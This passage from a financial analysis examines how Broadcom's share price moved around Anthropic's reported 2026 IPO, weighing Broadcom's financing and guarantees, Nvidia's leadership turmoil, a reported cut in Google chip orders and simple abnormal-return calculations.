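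On 2 September Broadcom raised its AI revenue forecast for fiscal 2027, as investors had wanted it to do in June. But the shares slipped 0.8 percent in after-hours trading, according to a Benzinga report carried by the brokerage Webull, and were down about 2.5 percent at the $358 price quoted by SentiSense. One reason was that Broadcom forecast total revenue of $34.8 billion for the next quarter, just under the $35.03 billion analysts expected. That shortfall of less than 1 percent should hardly outweigh the expected doubling of AI revenue, so investors seem either to have doubted the long-term forecasts or to have already priced them in.

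This fits Luria's view that the doubts concerned Broadcom's customers. By late October the shares had fallen another 8 percent, to $329.17. During those weeks Reuters revealed Broadcom's $42 billion loan agreement with Anthropic, which may have added to the doubts. The effect of those doubts on the share price is hard to isolate because the fall was gradual and investors had other reasons to sell.

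### The rise on 27 October

Broadcom's shares rose 4 percent on 27 October, to about $342, after Anthropic published its prospectus and Broadcom announced the $63 billion financing. The rise added more than $60 billion to Broadcom's market value. Broadcom's forecasts already included the equipment, so if the financing caused the rise, investors must have valued the greater certainty that Broadcom would be paid.

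Investors learned from the same announcement that Broadcom was taking on as much as $43 billion of new guarantees. If guarantees had been the main reason for the shares' decline, this should have pushed the price down. Investors apparently thought the benefits outweighed the extra risk, though Luria's upgrade came out at the same time and may have accounted for part of the gain.

The rise lasted barely a week. On 5 November investors sold AI shares heavily after the US midterm elections, and Broadcom closed at $291.53, its lowest in a year. It had lost 15 percent since 27 October, even though nothing had gone wrong with Anthropic's plan to list.

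### Broadcom's troubles and the sector's

Until late October, the weakness in Broadcom's shares was largely specific to the company. MarketWatch reported the shares down 2 percent for the year, while the PHLX Semiconductor Index was up 60 percent. (MarketWatch probably calculated the 2 percent during the rise on 27 October. Reuters' figures from June imply a loss of about 5 percent at the previous day's close.) On 3 June, Broadcom had been up 38 percent for the year. If the index had fallen as much as Broadcom between then and late October, it would have been up more than 130 percent by early June, which is very unlikely because Broadcom was one of its largest members.

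| Period | Broadcom | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June, during trading | −12.6% | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Micron and Qualcomm −1% to −7% |
| Start of the year to 27 October | −2% | PHLX Semiconductor Index +60% |
| Week of 9 November | +18% | Nvidia about −11% |
| 16 November, morning | −3.8% | AMD about −4%; Nvidia more than −2% |
| 13 November to midday on 20 November | −11.5% | Nvidia −23% and Nasdaq −10% for the full week |

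The falls in other chip shares on 4 June were also partly due to Broadcom, whose results had set off the selling, according to Reuters.

In November the pattern reversed. Nvidia's board was investigating Huang, and on the morning of 10 November Nvidia's shares fell 4 percent while Broadcom's and AMD's rose 3 percent (Moadel, 2026, *NVIDIA Falls 4% as Board Probe of Jensen Huang Weighs on Shares*). Huang resigned on 12 November, and Broadcom gained another 5.5 percent that day. AktienCheck's *Die Woche, in der Jensen Huang stürzte* (2026) put Nvidia's loss for the week at almost $500 billion. Benzinga called the week Broadcom's best ever relative to Nvidia.

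The rally began before the resignation, with a gain of 8.8 percent on Monday 9 November. Still, an investor who saw Broadcom rise 18 percent in the week before Anthropic's listing could easily have credited Anthropic by mistake. Most of the available explanations for the rise concern customers who might leave Nvidia for custom chips.

Redburn's downgrade on 13 November is a similar case. Broadcom fell 4.8 percent that day, but Harrison's warning about the guarantee may not fully explain the fall, because AMD fell about 9 percent the same day and Redburn hadn't downgraded it. Both companies had risen on Nvidia's troubles, and investors were now selling both. On the morning of Monday 16 November, Broadcom was down as much as 5 percent, and the memory makers Micron and SK Hynix were each down more than 5 percent. International Business Times reported that Commerzbank still considered the turmoil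 at Nvidia the main influence on investors' mood.

### The week of the listing

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34 percent above the offer price. They closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Shares Plunge Over 9% After Record IPO Debut* (2026).

24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Debut and What It Means for AI Spending* (2026) reports that chip shares fell going into the debut and Nvidia reached a new low. On television that day, the investor Jim Lebenthal argued that Anthropic's roughly $250 billion of cash would support spending on AI infrastructure. Analysts made a similar case for Broadcom, but investors at the time were selling shares in the chip companies that were expected to benefit.

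Broadcom's shares seem to have come through the listing fairly well, opening at $342.90 on Friday 20 November, about 1 percent below their close a week earlier. By 12:20 p.m. that day they had fallen 10.5 percent from the open to $306.97, and they did not really recover in the afternoon, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom (AVGO) Drops 10.5% Intraday, Dragging Key Partners Lower* (2026).

Broadcom's shares fell 11 percent, according to Seyfferth (2026) in *Google soll 2027 ein Fünftel weniger Broadcom-Chips bestellen*. One cause was a report that Google planned to order about a million fewer TPU 8i chips from Broadcom for 2027, a cut of a fifth.

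If Google needs fewer TPUs, Anthropic's leases also become riskier for Broadcom, because Google is the most likely buyer for any chips that Anthropic gives up. But if Google is only moving orders to another supplier, its demand for TPUs may be as strong as before, and Broadcom would mostly lose new sales.

The Google report can't account for the whole fall, because other chip companies did worse. Nvidia lost about 14 percent that Friday and AMD about 13 percent, according to *Anthropic’s $83 IPO* (Singh, 2026). But Nvidia was also reportedly facing a US accounting investigation, and a short seller (an investor who profits when a share falls) had published a critical report on AMD. Dell and the networking company Arista, which do business with Broadcom, each lost about 9 percent.

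Anthropic fell 8.5 percent to $88.91, 20 percent below Thursday's opening price. Almazora (2026) noted in *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* that investors had expected the listing to revive AI shares. Over the week, Nvidia lost 23 percent and the Nasdaq lost 10 percent, its worst week since 2020, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic IPO sets record in week of 10% Nasdaq decline* (2026).

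### Anthropic's recovery and Broadcom's

Anthropic's shares fell 9 percent on the morning of 24 November, dropping below the $83 offer price (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI computing capacity, fell 8 percent. Fortune reported that by 4 December Anthropic's shares stood at around $120, about 45 percent above the offer price.

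Broadcom's shares recovered much less than Anthropic's. They rose 2.3 percent on 30 November to close at $327.08, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results* (2026). That close was 6.5 percent above Broadcom's midday price on 20 November, while Anthropic's price on 4 December was about 35 percent above its 20 November close. The comparison is loose because the two periods end on different days. Some of Broadcom's gain probably came from a wider recovery, as EconoTimes also reported a 4.7 percent rise in the PHLX index on 30 November.

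There is no strong reason for Broadcom's and Anthropic's shares to move together. With Anthropic at $120 a share, Broadcom's $1.0 billion stake would have gained about $450 million, or 9 cents per Broadcom share. A high Anthropic share price is a sign that investors expect strong sales of Claude, which would be good for Broadcom, but they could still worry about Google's orders or Broadcom's guarantees.

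### How much of the IPO was already in the price

A share price can react to an IPO long before it happens. Suppose a successful IPO would make each Broadcom share worth $71 more, the difference between Luria's target and the price when he set it. If investors already think there is some chance of success, the price includes part of that gain, and it should rise only by the rest when the IPO succeeds:

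Rise on success = (1 − chance investors already assumed) × $71

| Chance investors already assumed | Rise when the IPO succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | $67 |
| 50% | $36 |
| 90% | $7 |

Luria thought the assumed chance was close to zero. If he was right about Anthropic, Broadcom's shares should have risen sharply when Anthropic listed. On the morning after the listing they opened only $14 above their 26 October close, and they had lost that gain by the end of the month. The price was then about 16.8 times expected fiscal 2027 earnings, based on the average estimate from mid-November, close to the 16.9 times before Luria's upgrade.

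But his argument covered two companies, and OpenAI had not listed. Investors may also have started to believe in Anthropic earlier than he thought. Broadcom's shares rose on the first news of the IPO in June, and Tan was calling it "an open secret" by early September. Once most investors expected the IPO to succeed, the remaining effect on Broadcom's share price might have been only a few dollars. The shares moved by more than $10 on several days in November, so a gain that small would be almost impossible to see.

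Economists try to separate one event from the rest of the market by calculating an abnormal return:

Abnormal return = share's return − (beta × market's return)

Beta measures how far a share usually moves when the market moves by 1 percent. In the week of the listing, the Nasdaq fell 10 percent and Broadcom fell 11.5 percent by midday on Friday. Broadcom would have done 1.5 percentage points worse than expected if its beta were 1, but 1.5 points better if it were 1.3. Both betas are invented but plausible. Neither calculation removes the effect of the Google report or of Nvidia's troubles.

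The price record is good evidence that Broadcom's shares did not make a large, lasting jump after the listing, but weak evidence against a small benefit. Broadcom might have fallen further if Anthropic's IPO had failed during the Nasdaq's worst week in six years. The benefit may also come as rent that Anthropic keeps paying in 2029, which investors in November 2026 had little reason to price precisely.

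Broadcom will report its fourth-quarter results after the market closes on 9 December, and Tan will then take analysts' questions. Goldman Sachs, which helped lead Anthropic's IPO, has lowered its Broadcom price target ahead of the results but still recommends buying the shares. If Tan confirms or denies the reported cut in Google's orders, the shares could easily move more in one evening than they did between the publication of Anthropic's prospectus and the end of November.
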